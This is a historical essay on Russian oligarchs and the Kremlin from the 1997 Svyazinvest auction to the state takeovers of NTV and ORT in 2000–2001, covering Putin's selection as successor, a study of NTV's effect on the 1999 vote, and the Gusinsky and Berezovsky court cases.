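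After loans for shares, the bankers expected officials to settle the winner in advance. Chubais, who had returned to the government in March, and Nemtsov wanted to sell to the highest bidder, partly because the budget badly needed the money. On 23 July, two days before the Svyazinvest auction, Gusinsky, Berezovsky and Potanin flew together to the south of France, where Chubais was on holiday. They later disagreed about what they had asked him for. Fossato and Baker (1997), in the news analysis *Russia*, reported that Gusinsky admitted only to a talk about the "general rules of the game", while Potanin accused the other two of seeking a back-room deal at a bargain price. According to *The Kremlin's Noose*, the proposed deal would have given Svyazinvest to Gusinsky and the next big company to Potanin. This account seems the most likely, since Potanin had little reason to travel with his rivals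 if he wanted an open contest. Chubais refused, and Berezovsky accused him of starting a war.

Euromoney's *The battle for Svyazinvest* (1997) reports that Fridman, for Gusinsky's group, and a banker for Potanin's side arrived with sealed bids shortly before five o'clock on 25 July. The minimum price was $1,180 million. Gusinsky's group bid $1,710 million and lost to Potanin's side, which bid $1,875 million, more than the roughly $1.7 billion at which a Merrill Lynch analyst valued the stake. Telefonica had been ready to add about $200 million to its half of the losing bid but cut back at the last minute. With that money, Gusinsky's group would have bid $1,910 million and won.

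The price was more than twice what the government had raised from all twelve loans-for-shares auctions. Even bankers on the losing side conceded that Potanin's group had won fairly. But it won mainly with other people's money. Soros contributed $900 million and the two Western firms about $475 million. Uneximbank put in roughly $500 million, which it raised by selling notes secured only by the Svyazinvest shares, because it could not borrow that much on its own credit.

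### The television war against the reformers

Within hours, channels friendly to the losing bidders attacked the sale. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, reported that Gusinsky's newspaper Segodnya ran the headline "The Money Stank". On ORT, the presenter Sergei Dorenko accused Potanin of paying through shady shell companies. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Nemtsov replied that the two media owners were acting out of spite and that Gusinsky's group had hoped to buy the shares "for a song". Gusinsky's group called this a barefaced lie.

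Apart from the price, the losers resented that Uneximbank had already obtained Norilsk Nickel and the oil company Sidanko cheaply, and Gusinsky and Fridman thought it was their turn. The Moscow Times' *Nemtsov's Ills as Warnings for Chubais*, a commentary from 1997, reported that bankers who had not bid at all were privately asking how long Chubais's team would go on favouring one bank, which most took to be Uneximbank. The suspicion grew in August, when Uneximbank's group won the resale of the 38 percent of Norilsk Nickel that it had held as security. Chernomyrdin first called for a postponement and then, after meeting Potanin and several officials, reportedly let the sale go ahead. Western analysts regarded the Norilsk sale as an insider deal left over from loans for shares, and Svyazinvest as the start of something more competitive.

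Berezovsky's associate Alex Goldfarb asked him why he would risk bringing down the government to get Gusinsky a telephone company. Berezovsky answered that he did not care who got the company, but objected to Chubais deciding alone, as though Chubais were the state. If he meant this, the dispute was over whether ministers could make decisions about property without the consent of the men who had paid for the 1996 campaign.

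Berezovsky and Gusinsky won some of what they demanded. Kokh resigned in mid-August, soon after Berezovsky told Dyachenko by telephone that Kokh must go. Chubais insisted that Kokh had long planned to leave, but Yeltsin contradicted him and said that some banks had been too close to Kokh's heart. The sale stood, however. That same month, Nemtsov told Yeltsin that either the ministers or the tycoons would win. After a silence, Yeltsin answered, "They are nobody. I don't know them." In September Nezavisimaya Gazeta, which Berezovsky now owned, ran a front-page attack on Chubais, and ORT reported that Potanin had supplied Nemtsov with strippers. Yeltsin summoned the businessmen to the Kremlin and told them to stop.

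On 4 November Chubais and Nemtsov asked Yeltsin to remove Berezovsky from the Security Council, and the Kremlin announced the dismissal the next day. Yeltsin later wrote that he had never liked Berezovsky and resented the belief that Berezovsky had special influence over him. A week after the dismissal, a journalist close to Gusinsky revealed on Ekho Moskvy that Chubais and members of his team had received an advance of nearly half a million dollars for a book on privatisation. The publisher belonged to Uneximbank, so the payment seriously damaged the reformers' claim to be neutral between the bankers. Yeltsin dismissed several of Chubais's colleagues.

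Everyone involved lost something. Berezovsky lost his government post. Chubais lost most of his team, and in March 1998 Yeltsin dismissed him along with Chernomyrdin and the rest of the cabinet. Potanin's minority stake in Svyazinvest did not give him control of the company, and Soros later called his own investment a mistake. The government lost the political calm it needed to sell the oil company Rosneft and a second block of Svyazinvest shares.

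Berezovsky recovered first. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hidden Hand In Moscow's Big Shuffle* reported that he hurried back from Switzerland a couple of days before Yeltsin dismissed the cabinet and hinted on television that changes were coming, although he claimed to have learned of the dismissals from the news. In April he became executive secretary of the Commonwealth of Independent States, the association of former Soviet republics. This does not prove that he arranged the reshuffle, and his record in Nizhny Novgorod suggests that Yumashev or Dyachenko may have told him about it instead.

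The alliance of 1996 never re-formed. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that by June 1998 the tycoons were already supporting different successors to Yeltsin. Gusinsky was moving towards his old ally Luzhkov, the mayor of Moscow. Potanin stayed with Yeltsin's entourage, which then seemed to be grooming Nemtsov. From the Svyazinvest auction onwards, a Russian ruler could always use one television owner against the other.

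### The default of August 1998

The government had been covering its deficit by selling short-term rouble bonds, and Russian banks were heavy buyers. Many of the banks had also borrowed dollars abroad, assuming the exchange rate would hold. In 1998 the price of oil fell, investors sold roubles, and the government had to pay ever higher interest to replace bonds as they came due. On 17 August it let the rouble fall, stopped payments on its rouble bonds and declared a 90-day moratorium on many private debts to foreigners. The rouble lost more than half its value within a few weeks.

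The banks' government bonds were frozen, their dollar debts cost far more in roubles, and depositors rushed to withdraw their savings. Smolensky's group, by then called SBS-Agro, collapsed, and so did Khodorkovsky's Menatep and Potanin's Uneximbank. Fridman's Alfa Bank survived. Khodorkovsky and Potanin kept Yukos and Norilsk Nickel, the basis of their later fortunes. Both companies sold their products abroad for dollars and paid their workers in cheaper roubles.

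It did change what they could offer a politician. Few of them could still handle the state's money as they had in 1996, and television was the most valuable thing a tycoon could still give or refuse. Gusinsky had already staked his future on television. In January 1997 he had stepped down as chairman of his bank to run a new company, Media-Most, of which he personally owned about 70 percent, according to RFE/RL (1998).

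The default also led to a change of prime minister. The Duma rejected Chernomyrdin's return, and in September Yeltsin appointed Yevgeny Primakov, the foreign minister and a former head of foreign intelligence, whom the Communists could support.

### Why the Family needed a successor

The Family was the circle of relatives and advisers around Yeltsin in his second term. A Los Angeles Times (2000) reconstruction lists Dyachenko, Yumashev, Berezovsky and Abramovich among its members. Alexander Voloshin, a former business partner of Berezovsky, joined in 1999 as Yeltsin's chief of staff. Yeltsin could not run again when his second term ended in 2000, and his health was so poor that he might not last until then.

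Several people in the circle also had reason to fear prosecutors. In the Mabetex affair, Swiss investigators suspected that a construction company had paid Kremlin officials for contracts to renovate government buildings. On 14 July 1999 they announced a money-laundering case against Pavel Borodin, the head of the Kremlin's property department, his wife and 22 other, unnamed senior Russians. Asked whether they were investigating Yeltsin or his daughter, one investigator said "Not yet." In the Aeroflot affair, Russian prosecutors investigated two Swiss companies that handled the airline's foreign revenue. They issued a warrant for Berezovsky's arrest in April 1999 and dropped it a week later, after he answered their questions. He blamed Primakov for the case.

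About two thirds of voters approved of Primakov in the spring of 1999, and although he was not openly disloyal to Yeltsin, he could have won the presidency without owing the Family anything. Yeltsin dismissed him on 12 May, three days before the Duma was due to vote on impeachment. The impeachment failed, and Sergei Stepashin, the interior minister, became prime minister.

According to *The Kremlin's Noose*, the Family then sent Berezovsky to offer Luzhkov Yeltsin's support for the presidency if he would grant the circle legal immunity and leave the results of privatisation alone. Luzhkov refused because he thought the Family was finished and wanted to be with the winners. During the summer he and Primakov moved towards an alliance, which became the bloc Fatherland–All Russia. Gusinsky supported them. At the end of May his presenter, Kiselyov, had shown viewers of Itogi a chart of the president's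 circle labelled "Family", a name few Russians had heard before, and suggested that its members hid corrupt money abroad.

The offer to Luzhkov is the clearest evidence that Yeltsin's circle wanted a successor who would grant it immunity. Any candidate could promise this, but nobody could make him keep the promise after his inauguration, so the Family needed someone whose loyalty it trusted.

### Who chose Putin?

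Vladimir Putin was 46, a former KGB officer who had been a deputy to Anatoly Sobchak, the mayor of St Petersburg, before he moved to Moscow in 1996. He worked briefly for Borodin, and from March 1997 he ran the Kremlin's financial inspectorate. Within two months he had audited a third of Russia's regions and charged 260 officials, but he was careful about whom he offended. He covered up a scandal over illegal arms transfers that involved a former defence minister. He once sent Nemtsov a file that portrayed Chubais's circle as corrupt and let him decide what to do with it. In July 1998 Yeltsin made him head of the FSB, the main successor to the KGB. Sobchak, who had fled abroad in 1997 to escape corruption charges, praised Putin's inability to betray anyone, which may have been his best recommendation to people who expected to need protection themselves.

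Berezovsky and his associates claimed he had picked Putin and pushed him forward. Berezovsky and Putin had known each other since the early 1990s, when Putin helped LogoVAZ set up a dealership in St Petersburg. In February 1999, while Primakov's government was pursuing Berezovsky, Putin came to a birthday party for Berezovsky's partner and said he did not care what Primakov thought. In mid-July, by this account, the Family sent Berezovsky to Biarritz, where Putin was on holiday, to persuade Putin to become prime minister.

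Some journalists accept much of this. Kiselyov (2013), the former Itogi presenter, wrote after Berezovsky's death that Berezovsky had helped bring Putin to power. Riefer (2016), in *Yeltsin's foundation, Putin's Russia*, calls Putin Berezovsky's disciple, but this retrospective is weak evidence. It describes Yeltsin abandoning Nemtsov for Putin in August 1999, but Nemtsov had been out of the government for a year by then, and Putin replaced Stepashin as prime minister.

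Yumashev denies the claim. In a public interview summarized in The Moscow Times' *He Tried to Fire Putin Twice* (2019), he said that he, the Family and Berezovsky had nothing to do with the choice, and that preparing a successor had been Yeltsin's own task. He also said that Primakov had twice tried to dismiss Putin from the FSB and that Yeltsin had prevented it. Yumashev had an interest in this version because he had since become Yeltsin's son-in-law, and Putin had made him an adviser in 2018. The introduction to a BBC interview with him, *How Putin was granted the power to lead Russia*, credits him with a key role in the events.

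Yeltsin's memoirs give a third version, in which he had already chosen Putin in the spring and used Stepashin as a stopgap until the time was right. Yumashev contradicted this, telling Yeltsin's biographer that Stepashin had been a serious candidate until he seemed unable to cope with Chechnya and the coming Duma election. The banker Sergei Pugachyov gave a fourth version in a 2015 television interview reported by The Moscow Times. He said that he, Dyachenko and Yumashev had run the operation, and he too denied that Berezovsky had picked Putin.

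Each man enlarged or reduced his own part to suit himself, so evidence from before August 1999 is worth more than their recollections. In May 1999, Berezovsky and Abramovich wanted the railways minister, Nikolai Aksenenko, as prime minister. Stepashin said that Yeltsin seriously considered Aksenenko until Chubais hurried to the president's residence and changed Yeltsin's mind. The Jamestown Foundation's *Berezovsky Denies Having Played Role in Choosing Cabinet* reports that Berezovsky told a press conference on 4 June that he still supported Alexander Lebed, then governor of Krasnoyarsk, for the presidency. He may have been hiding his real preference. But he had just lost the argument over the prime minister and was publicly backing Lebed in June, so he probably did not choose the next president in July.

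Most likely, Dyachenko, Yumashev and Voloshin favoured Putin and Yeltsin made the decision, while Berezovsky supported it, perhaps carried the message to Biarritz, and later provided what Putin lacked as a candidate. On 9 August 1999 Yeltsin dismissed Stepashin, appointed Putin prime minister and named him as his preferred successor.

### Unity and the attack on Luzhkov and Primakov

The candidate lacked a party and public recognition. Berezovsky had planned the television campaign at the end of June on a yacht off St Tropez, according to Alexander Khinshtein, a journalist hostile to him. There he told a few associates that Dorenko would return to ORT to destroy Primakov and Luzhkov. When someone asked how the Family would react, Berezovsky supposedly answered that it would do whatever he proposed because it had no other choice.

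Dorenko's weekly programme attacked the two men through the autumn. It showed film of a hip operation to suggest that Primakov, who had recently had one, was too frail to govern, and it portrayed Luzhkov as corrupt. NTV continued to attack the Family. The Kremlin meanwhile used state power against Gusinsky. It pressed the state-owned Vneshekonombank to back out of a loan agreement with Media-Most, then announced that the company was insolvent. Berezovsky, Gusinsky's rival, claimed in a newspaper that Media-Most owed more than $1 billion. In July Putin, still head of the FSB, opened an investigation into the businesses of Luzhkov's wife. Luzhkov denounced it on NTV, and within days the prosecutor's office said there was no case. Stepashin had opposed these methods, and Nemtsov thought Stepashin lost his job because of his mildness.

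Unity, the Kremlin's new party, was a few months old when it fought the Duma election of 19 December. It had almost no programme except support for Putin. Berezovsky helped create it and won a seat in the Duma as a Putin loyalist.

Over the same months a war made Putin the most popular politician in Russia. In early August the Chechen commander Shamil Basayev led a raid into the neighbouring republic of Dagestan. In September bombs in apartment buildings in Moscow and two other cities killed nearly 300 people, and Putin sent the army back into Chechnya. Stepashin later said that the Kremlin had been planning a limited advance since March. Berezovsky's part in these events is still unclear. He had discussed a plan for a raid with a Chechen politician in the spring, and said that he disliked it and passed it on to Stepashin. His enemies accused him of paying for the raid. From exile he accused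 the FSB of planting the bombs to help Putin. Nobody has proved either accusation.

Berezovsky's influence over Putin was already small. In early September he urged the new prime minister to avoid a full war and bring Basayev into a coalition government in Chechnya. By Berezovsky's own account, Putin ordered him to end all contact with Chechens and hinted at what the security services were saying about him. Putin later wrote that nobody was carrying out Berezovsky's proposals because they were unrealistic. The exchange came within weeks of Putin's appointment, while he still needed ORT's Sunday broadcasts.

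In December the Communists won 24 percent of the party vote and Unity won 23 percent. Fatherland–All Russia won only 13 percent, which ended Primakov's chances of becoming president.

### The effect of NTV on the vote

Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, used this election to measure how far television changed votes. Viewers choose what they watch, so comparing NTV's audience with everyone else would mix the channel's effect with opinions people already held. The economists instead compared places with and without access to NTV. It was the only national channel independent of the government, and its signal reached about three quarters of the population. NTV had inherited transmitters from a state educational service, and once the economists allowed for differences such as a town's size and wealth, whether a place could receive the channel was close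 to accidental. They could therefore attribute differences in the vote between otherwise similar places to NTV.

Where people could receive NTV:

- the vote for Unity was 8.9 percentage points lower
- the combined vote for the main opposition parties was 6.3 points higher
- turnout was 3.8 points lower.

The fall in turnout suggests that some people whom NTV put off Unity stayed at home instead of switching to another party.

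The same economists also used a survey that asked people about a month before the election how they intended to vote, and afterwards how they had voted. NTV viewers were more likely to vote for the opposition even after accounting for their earlier intentions, so the result does not simply reflect opponents of the Kremlin choosing the channel. The survey, which Enikolopov and colleagues summarise in an appendix, also shows that voters moved towards Unity late. Before the election, 11 percent intended to vote for it and 13 percent for Fatherland–All Russia. Afterwards, 28 percent said they had voted for Unity. The official figure was 23 percent, so some people probably claimed falsely to have backed a winner, but Unity still roughly doubled its support in a month. In late November, Putin had announced that he would vote for it himself.

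A rough calculation gives the scale. If the effect was the same wherever NTV was available, and the channel had not existed, Unity's national share would have been about:

23.3 + (0.75 × 8.9) ≈ 30 percent

This is a very large effect for a single channel in a single campaign. Unity and Fatherland–All Russia were both new, so many voters had no old loyalty to either and little information apart from television. The effect would probably be smaller in a country with settled parties. The study cannot measure what ORT did for Unity, because ORT reached almost everyone and left no comparable places without it. But if a channel that opposed the government could take nearly nine points from it, ORT's campaign presumably helped Unity considerably.

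The result confirms that owning a national channel gave a tycoon real power over votes, which the evidence from 1996 could not establish. That power gave the Kremlin a strong reason to take it away. Berezovsky and Gusinsky had used their channels against each other, and together they had shown Putin how much damage a hostile channel could do to him.

### Who paid for what

The evidence on money is thinner than the evidence on broadcasts:

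| Tycoon | Side in 1999–2000 | Contribution | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berezovsky | Putin and Unity | ORT's campaign; help in creating Unity | Strong for ORT; his account of Unity's funding is his own |
| Abramovich | The Family | Lobbied for Aksenenko in May 1999 | Stepashin's account; no established sum for Unity or Putin |
| Pugachyov | Putin | Says he helped to run the succession | His own claim, made in 2015 |
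| Gusinsky | Luzhkov and Primakov | NTV, Segodnya and Ekho Moskvy | Strong |
| Potanin | Yeltsin's circle, as of 1998 | No established payment | Weak |
| Khodorkovsky | Not established | No established payment | None |

Berezovsky later said that the money for Unity, the Kremlin's party, had come from Aeroflot, with Putin's knowledge and consent. Berezovsky's associates had run the airline's finances, and the state owned most of it. If he was telling the truth, Unity was funded partly at the state's expense, much as public money had probably passed through the bankers' hands in 1996. Yeltsin, Yumashev, Pugachyov and Berezovsky's circle do not describe Khodorkovsky as taking part in the succession, though he is often grouped with the men who made Putin president.

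### The resignation and the vote of March 2000

On 31 December 1999 Yeltsin resigned on television, and Putin became acting president. One of Putin's first decrees, signed the same day, gave Yeltsin immunity from prosecution. The resignation brought the presidential election forward from June to 26 March, which left Putin's rivals less time to organise and reduced the risk that the war would become unpopular before the vote.

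Luzhkov did not run, and Primakov withdrew in February. Putin won in the first round with 53 percent of the vote to Zyuganov's 29. Berezovsky's seat in the Duma protected him from arrest while he held it. Gusinsky had supported the losing side, and his company was deep in debt.

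## Television taken from Gusinsky and Berezovsky, 2000–2001

After the March 2000 presidential election, Gusinsky still controlled NTV through his company Media-Most, and Berezovsky controlled ORT. By mid-April 2001 both men were living abroad and the state controlled both channels, in NTV's case through Gazprom.

### Gusinsky's debts and arrest

NTV stayed critical of Putin even when he was the likely winner. Early in 2000 its satirical puppet show, Kukly, portrayed him as the ugly dwarf from an E. T. A. Hoffmann tale whom everyone admires because of a fairy's spell. Two days before the vote, the channel broadcast a studio debate about an incident in Ryazan. During the apartment bombings of 1999, residents there had found sacks in their basement that looked like a bomb. The FSB said that its own officers had put them there as an exercise and that they held sugar. Viktor Shenderovich, who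 wrote for Kukly, later said that an official had named three conditions for peace with the Kremlin: different reporting on Chechnya, no more attacks on the Family, and no Putin puppet. No document confirms his account.

Debt made Gusinsky vulnerable. Media-Most had borrowed heavily abroad to expand, and Gazprom, which already held a large minority stake in NTV, had guaranteed the loans. When Media-Most failed to repay one of them in March 2000, Gazprom had to pay about $211 million and wanted shares in return. The state controlled Gazprom, so Gusinsky now owed money to a company that answered to the president he was attacking.

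The criminal case against Gusinsky is unusually well documented because he later sued Russia over it. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Gusinskiy v. Russia* (2004) sets out the events from both sides' submissions. In November 1999 Nikolayev, an investigator from the Prosecutor General's Office, questioned Gusinsky about Russian Video, a state company that had passed a broadcasting licence to a private firm linked to Media-Most. Nikolayev opened a fraud case on 15 March 2000, eleven days before the presidential election. On 11 May, four days after Putin's inauguration and after Gazprom had broken off talks about Media-Most's debts, prosecutors and FSB officers searched the company's Moscow offices.

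In June the prosecutors summoned Gusinsky, who was abroad, as a witness in a different case. He came back to Moscow for the interview, and on 13 June Nikolayev had him arrested and sent to Butyrka prison. The charge was that in 1996 and 1997 he had cheated the state out of a television channel worth $10 million. Putin, who was visiting Spain, said the arrest had surprised him and that he could not reach the prosecutor general by telephone.

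Under Russian law, Gusinsky should not have been in prison. In May the Duma had passed an amnesty for holders of state honours, and he held the Friendship of the Peoples Order. The government later claimed that the investigator, Nikolayev, learned of the award only on 16 June, the day he released Gusinsky. But Nikolayev had written it down himself at the interview in November.

### Annex 6

While Gusinsky was in prison, the press minister, Mikhail Lesin, offered to have the charges dropped if Gusinsky sold Media-Most to Gazprom at a price Gazprom would set. Gusinsky signed on 20 July. Annex 6 to the contract made the sale conditional on the end of the criminal case and on his freedom to leave Russia. It also required Media-Most's companies, shareholders and managers to renounce any statement that would "lead to the discrediting of the State institutions". Lesin also signed the annex.

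On 26 July Nikolayev closed the case. In his order he maintained that Gusinsky had broken the law but credited him with "sincere repentance", on the grounds that he had voluntarily transferred Media-Most shares to a state-controlled company. Gusinsky left Russia the same day. Media-Most then refused to carry out the sale, because Gusinsky had agreed to it under duress.

Later accounts often treat the arrest and the sale as a single event. *European Court of Human Rights condemns Russia in media case*, from the Committee to Protect Journalists, an American press-freedom group, describes prosecutors releasing Gusinsky after he agreed to sell. He may well have promised this in his cell, but he signed nearly five weeks after his release. By then the pressure on him came from a charge that carried five to ten years in prison and from an order not to leave the country, which Nikolayev had repeatedly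 refused to lift.

His refusal to sell led to a second case. On 19 September Gazprom asked the prosecutors to examine how Media-Most had obtained and spent its loans, and eight days later Nikolayev opened a fraud investigation. Spanish police arrested Gusinsky at Russia's request on 11 December, and he spent ten days in prison before a court granted bail of $5.5 million and put him under house arrest in his villa. A Moscow district court ruled on 26 December that the new investigation was unlawful because the evidence did not point to fraud. The city court overturned the ruling ten days later, holding that nobody could appeal against a decision to open a criminal case.

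The state threatened Gusinsky before it offered him the July agreement, which attracted him only because he was facing prison. Prosecutors did drop the first case as promised, but the Moscow Times commentary *Gusinsky ruling leads to a slippery slope* goes too far in suggesting that the state turned from "the carrot" to "the stick" only after he backed out.

### The Kremlin meeting and the 2000 bargain

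On 28 July 2000, two days after Gusinsky left the country, Putin received 21 leading businessmen in the Kremlin. Nemtsov, who now led a liberal party in the Duma, had helped arrange the meeting. Potanin and Khodorkovsky attended, but Gusinsky, Berezovsky and Abramovich did not.

The guests were worried about their property. Earlier that month, prosecutors had demanded that Potanin pay the state another $140 million for Norilsk Nickel, and the tax police had opened cases against Lukoil and AvtoVAZ. Putin assured the guests that he did not intend to reverse the privatisations. When they complained about officials, he replied that they had largely built this state themselves, through political structures they controlled, and should not blame the mirror for what it showed.

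The meeting became famous for the 2000 bargain, the unwritten understanding that tycoons could keep their property if they stayed out of politics. The assurance about privatisation was public, but the condition about politics comes mostly from later accounts, and it is unclear how much it ruled out. It may have covered donations to opposition parties and campaigns against tax bills, or only hostile television channels. The term "bargain" probably best describes how Putin treated the tycoons from that summer onwards, a pattern that people later traced back to one conversation.

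The closest thing to a written version is Annex 6, which Gusinsky had signed eight days earlier. It also offered a businessman safety in return for silence about the state, but he had to give up his company too.

### Why the other tycoons stood aside

The day after Gusinsky's arrest, seventeen businessmen, including Potanin and Khodorkovsky, signed a letter asking the prosecutor general to release him and offering to vouch for him. No comparable appeal followed when prosecutors opened the second case or when they pursued Berezovsky.

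One reason is that many of the other oligarchs disliked both men. Gusinsky and Berezovsky had used their channels to attack Potanin and the reformers after the Svyazinvest auction in 1997, and to attack each other in 1999. Some bankers may have expected fewer such attacks with the two men gone.

The July investigations gave each tycoon his own reason to keep quiet. Prosecutors could investigate the origins of almost any fortune made in the 1990s, and Potanin was under threat over the Norilsk Nickel shares he had obtained through the loans-for-shares scheme. If he defended Gusinsky and the others did not, he would face the prosecutors alone. After 28 July he could also gain from silence, because Putin had just promised not to touch his property.

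Even if the oligarchs had united, they would have had little to withhold from Putin. The 1998 default had ruined most of their banks, and rising oil prices had brought the budget into surplus, so he did not need their loans. His next election was three and a half years away. Only hostile television could still hurt him, and the only tycoons with a national channel were Gusinsky and Berezovsky, the two men he was removing.

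### Berezovsky's break with Putin

Berezovsky fell out with Putin over the regions before they fell out over television. In May 2000 Putin divided Russia into seven federal districts under his envoys and sent bills to the Duma that would remove regional governors from the upper house of parliament and let the president dismiss them. Berezovsky attacked these plans in an open letter at the end of the month. In mid-July he resigned from the Duma, saying he would build a "constructive opposition", and gave up his parliamentary immunity from arrest.

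The dates below come mainly from the chronology in *Berezovsky v Abramovich* (Gloster 2012), which is based largely on facts both sides accepted. On 12 August 2000 the nuclear submarine Kursk sank in the Barents Sea with 118 men aboard. Putin stayed on holiday for several days, and ORT criticised his handling of the disaster. When he met the sailors' families, he blamed television owners who, he said, had spent ten years stealing money and ruining the armed forces. In early September ORT's managers took Dorenko's programme off the air. Berezovsky still held his minority stake, but it gave him little say over the broadcasts once the state's representatives and the station's managers stopped deferring to him.

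On 4 September Berezovsky published another letter to Putin, saying he had received an ultimatum to hand over his ORT shares or follow Gusinsky. He proposed placing the shares in a trust run by journalists. The following week Putin said publicly that Berezovsky was changing from a witness to a suspect in the Aeroflot case.

Prosecutors had opened the Aeroflot case in January 1999, under Primakov, and closed the part against Berezovsky on 4 November 1999, when ORT was attacking the Kremlin's opponents and the Duma election was six weeks away. They revived it within weeks of the Kursk broadcasts. No document links either decision to television, and prosecutors had grounds to investigate, because Berezovsky and his friend Nikolai Glushkov had received income from a Swiss company, Andava, that handled Aeroflot's money. But the evidence from 1996 and 1997 changed little between November 1999 and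 September 2000, while Berezovsky's relations with Putin worsened.

Prosecutors questioned Berezovsky on 17 October. In an interview that Le Figaro published on 26 October, Putin said that the state held "a big club" and would use it on the oligarchs only once. Four days later a prosecutor announced on television that he would bring new charges, and Berezovsky fled to France. Glushkov stayed in Moscow, and officers arrested him on 7 December when he went to the Prosecutor's Office for an interview.

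### The sale of the ORT stake

There are two incompatible accounts of how Berezovsky lost his shares, both from the London trial eleven years later.

Berezovsky said that Voloshin, Putin's chief of staff, and then Putin himself told him at the Kremlin in late August 2000 to surrender the shares or go to prison. He refused until Glushkov was arrested. Abramovich then visited him at Cap d'Antibes in southern France, said that Putin and Voloshin had sent him, and promised that Glushkov would go free if Berezovsky sold. Berezovsky said that he accepted $175 million only to free Glushkov, who nevertheless remained in prison.

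In Abramovich's version, Berezovsky's partner Badri Patarkatsishvili offered him the shares in October. Abramovich said he had no interest in the media but eventually agreed to pay $100 million, then raised the price to $150 million because Berezovsky was reluctant. He thought they had settled this around 6 November, a month before Glushkov's arrest, and denied making any threat.

Gloster accepted the evidence of Voloshin and Abramovich and found that Berezovsky had not proved any of the threats. Her finding deserves weight because she heard all three men under cross-examination. Berezovsky also seems to have tired of ORT before the Kursk sank. On 4 July 2000, newspapers reported that he was "seriously thinking" of giving his stake back to the state unless it began to pay the channel's costs.

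However, Berezovsky had made his claim of an ultimatum in print within days of the alleged meetings, so he did not invent it for the trial. Voloshin, who contradicted him, had headed the presidential administration that stood accused. And even if Abramovich's account is completely true, the sale still depended on the Kremlin. Abramovich consulted Voloshin before buying and said that the purchase would not have gone ahead if Voloshin had objected. He also discussed it with Putin. By his account, Putin was not interested in the shares themselves but wanted Berezovsky and Patarkatsishvili to give up control and "stop influencing the content of the programmes". Abramovich pointed out that the state could have given ORT's broadcasting licence to another company.

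The written record shows that prosecutors applied pressure, the president made a public threat, and the buyer cleared the sale with the Kremlin beforehand. The only evidence that anyone also threatened Berezovsky in private is his own account.

### The seizure of NTV

Gazprom took over NTV in April 2001. At a shareholders' meeting on 3 April, it replaced the channel's board and management. Alfred Kokh, who had lost his post as privatisation minister in 1997 after the Svyazinvest auction and now ran Gazprom's media division, became chairman. Boris Jordan, an American banker, became general director. Kiselyov and many of his journalists refused to recognise the new management and occupied the studios, and thousands of people demonstrated for them in Moscow. In the early hours of 14 April, Gazprom's security guards took over the building, and Kiselyov left with much of his staff. Within days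 the newspaper Segodnya had closed and the staff of the news magazine Itogi had lost their jobs.

On 4 April, the day after the shareholders' meeting, Spain's National Court refused to extradite Gusinsky. The judges found several things about the case peculiar, including a share-sale agreement with a second signature that Gusinsky said belonged to a member of the Russian government. The ruling kept him out of a Russian prison but came too late to help him keep his company.

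The takeover was to some extent an ordinary business matter, and Gazprom could present it as one. Media-Most had borrowed more than it could repay, and a private creditor might also have replaced the management. But the takeover was also tied to the criminal case against Gusinsky. A private creditor could not have had him arrested, asked him to sell while he was in prison and obtained a minister's signature on the terms.

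Many of the NTV journalists moved to TV-6, a smaller channel that Berezovsky still controlled from abroad. Lukoil's pension fund, a minority shareholder, sued to have TV-6 wound up because its debts exceeded its assets. The courts agreed, and in January 2002 TV-6, the last national channel controlled by an opposition tycoon, went off the air. Lukoil itself had faced a tax investigation in July 2000. Nobody has shown that the Kremlin requested the lawsuit, but a minority investor had little to gain from closing a channel whose audience was growing.

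### The judgment in Strasbourg

On 19 May 2004, the European Court of Human Rights ruled on Gusinsky's arrest. It found that the prosecutors had enough evidence to "satisfy an objective observer" that he might have committed fraud in the Russian Video affair. But it found his detention unlawful, both because of the amnesty and because Russian law let the authorities hold suspects without charge in "exceptional circumstances" that it never defined.

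The more important finding was a violation of Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids governments to restrict rights for any purpose but the permitted one. Such a violation is hard to prove because officials seldom write down a hidden motive, but Lesin had signed Annex 6, which tied the end of the prosecution to the sale. The Russian government did not dispute this link, or that the investigator had counted the transfer of shares as a reason to close the case. It argued only that Gusinsky had not shown he would have stayed in prison if he had refused. The judges concluded unanimously that the authorities had detained him partly to intimidate him, and that a state may not use criminal proceedings "as part of commercial bargaining strategies".

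Gusinsky had asked for a symbolic 87 cents for his distress. The court held that the judgment itself was sufficient compensation and awarded €88,000 towards his legal costs. It did not order Russia to return Media-Most. By then Gazprom had controlled NTV for three years.

### Krysha in a London court

Berezovsky sued Abramovich for more than $5.6 billion in England, where he had settled in exile. He faced arrest if he returned to Russia, and Abramovich's side accepted that he would have difficulty getting a fair trial there. He claimed that he, Patarkatsishvili and Abramovich had agreed in 1995 to share the oil company Sibneft, half for Abramovich and half for the other two, and that in 2001 Abramovich had frightened them into selling their half for $1.3 billion, far below its value. He made a similar claim to part of the aluminium company RusAl. The agreements he alleged were all oral, and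 nobody had made notes of them at the time.

Abramovich answered that Berezovsky had never owned any of Sibneft and had only been selling him krysha, or protection. Berezovsky supplied the political kind, mainly by lobbying Yeltsin's circle for the decree that created Sibneft and for its privatisation. Patarkatsishvili, who had a reputation for being tough and having even tougher contacts, supplied physical protection. The two sides agreed that Abramovich would not have succeeded without Berezovsky's influence, but disagreed about whether it entitled Berezovsky to shares or only to an income.

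In the *Executive Summary of the Full Judgment of Gloster J* (2012), the judge accepted that Abramovich had paid Berezovsky and Patarkatsishvili for krysha, or protection. He contributed to the costs of ORT and to Berezovsky's other expenses, and negotiated the amount each year with Patarkatsishvili. The two men expected more when Sibneft earned more, but they had no right to a fixed share of its profits. She wrote that the relationship might have led them to feel that they "owned" Abramovich, but that it did not make them owners of his company.

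Krysha was a personal obligation that no court could enforce, since it consisted of buying political favours or protection by force. Gloster also considered whether the partnership Berezovsky described would have been valid in Russian law if it had existed. She concluded that it would not:

- The men had never settled what each of them would contribute or which profits they would share.
- Berezovsky would have earned his share only if officials made the decisions he wanted, and Russian law does not allow such payments. Russia's Constitutional Court had stated the principle in 2007, in a case about lawyers' success fees.
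- The vague terms, the lack of a written contract and the questionable nature of his services all suggested that the men meant their agreement to be binding in honour only.

Berezovsky weakened his own case on the second point by testifying that he had offered Yeltsin ORT's support in the 1996 election in return for favourable decisions on Sibneft.

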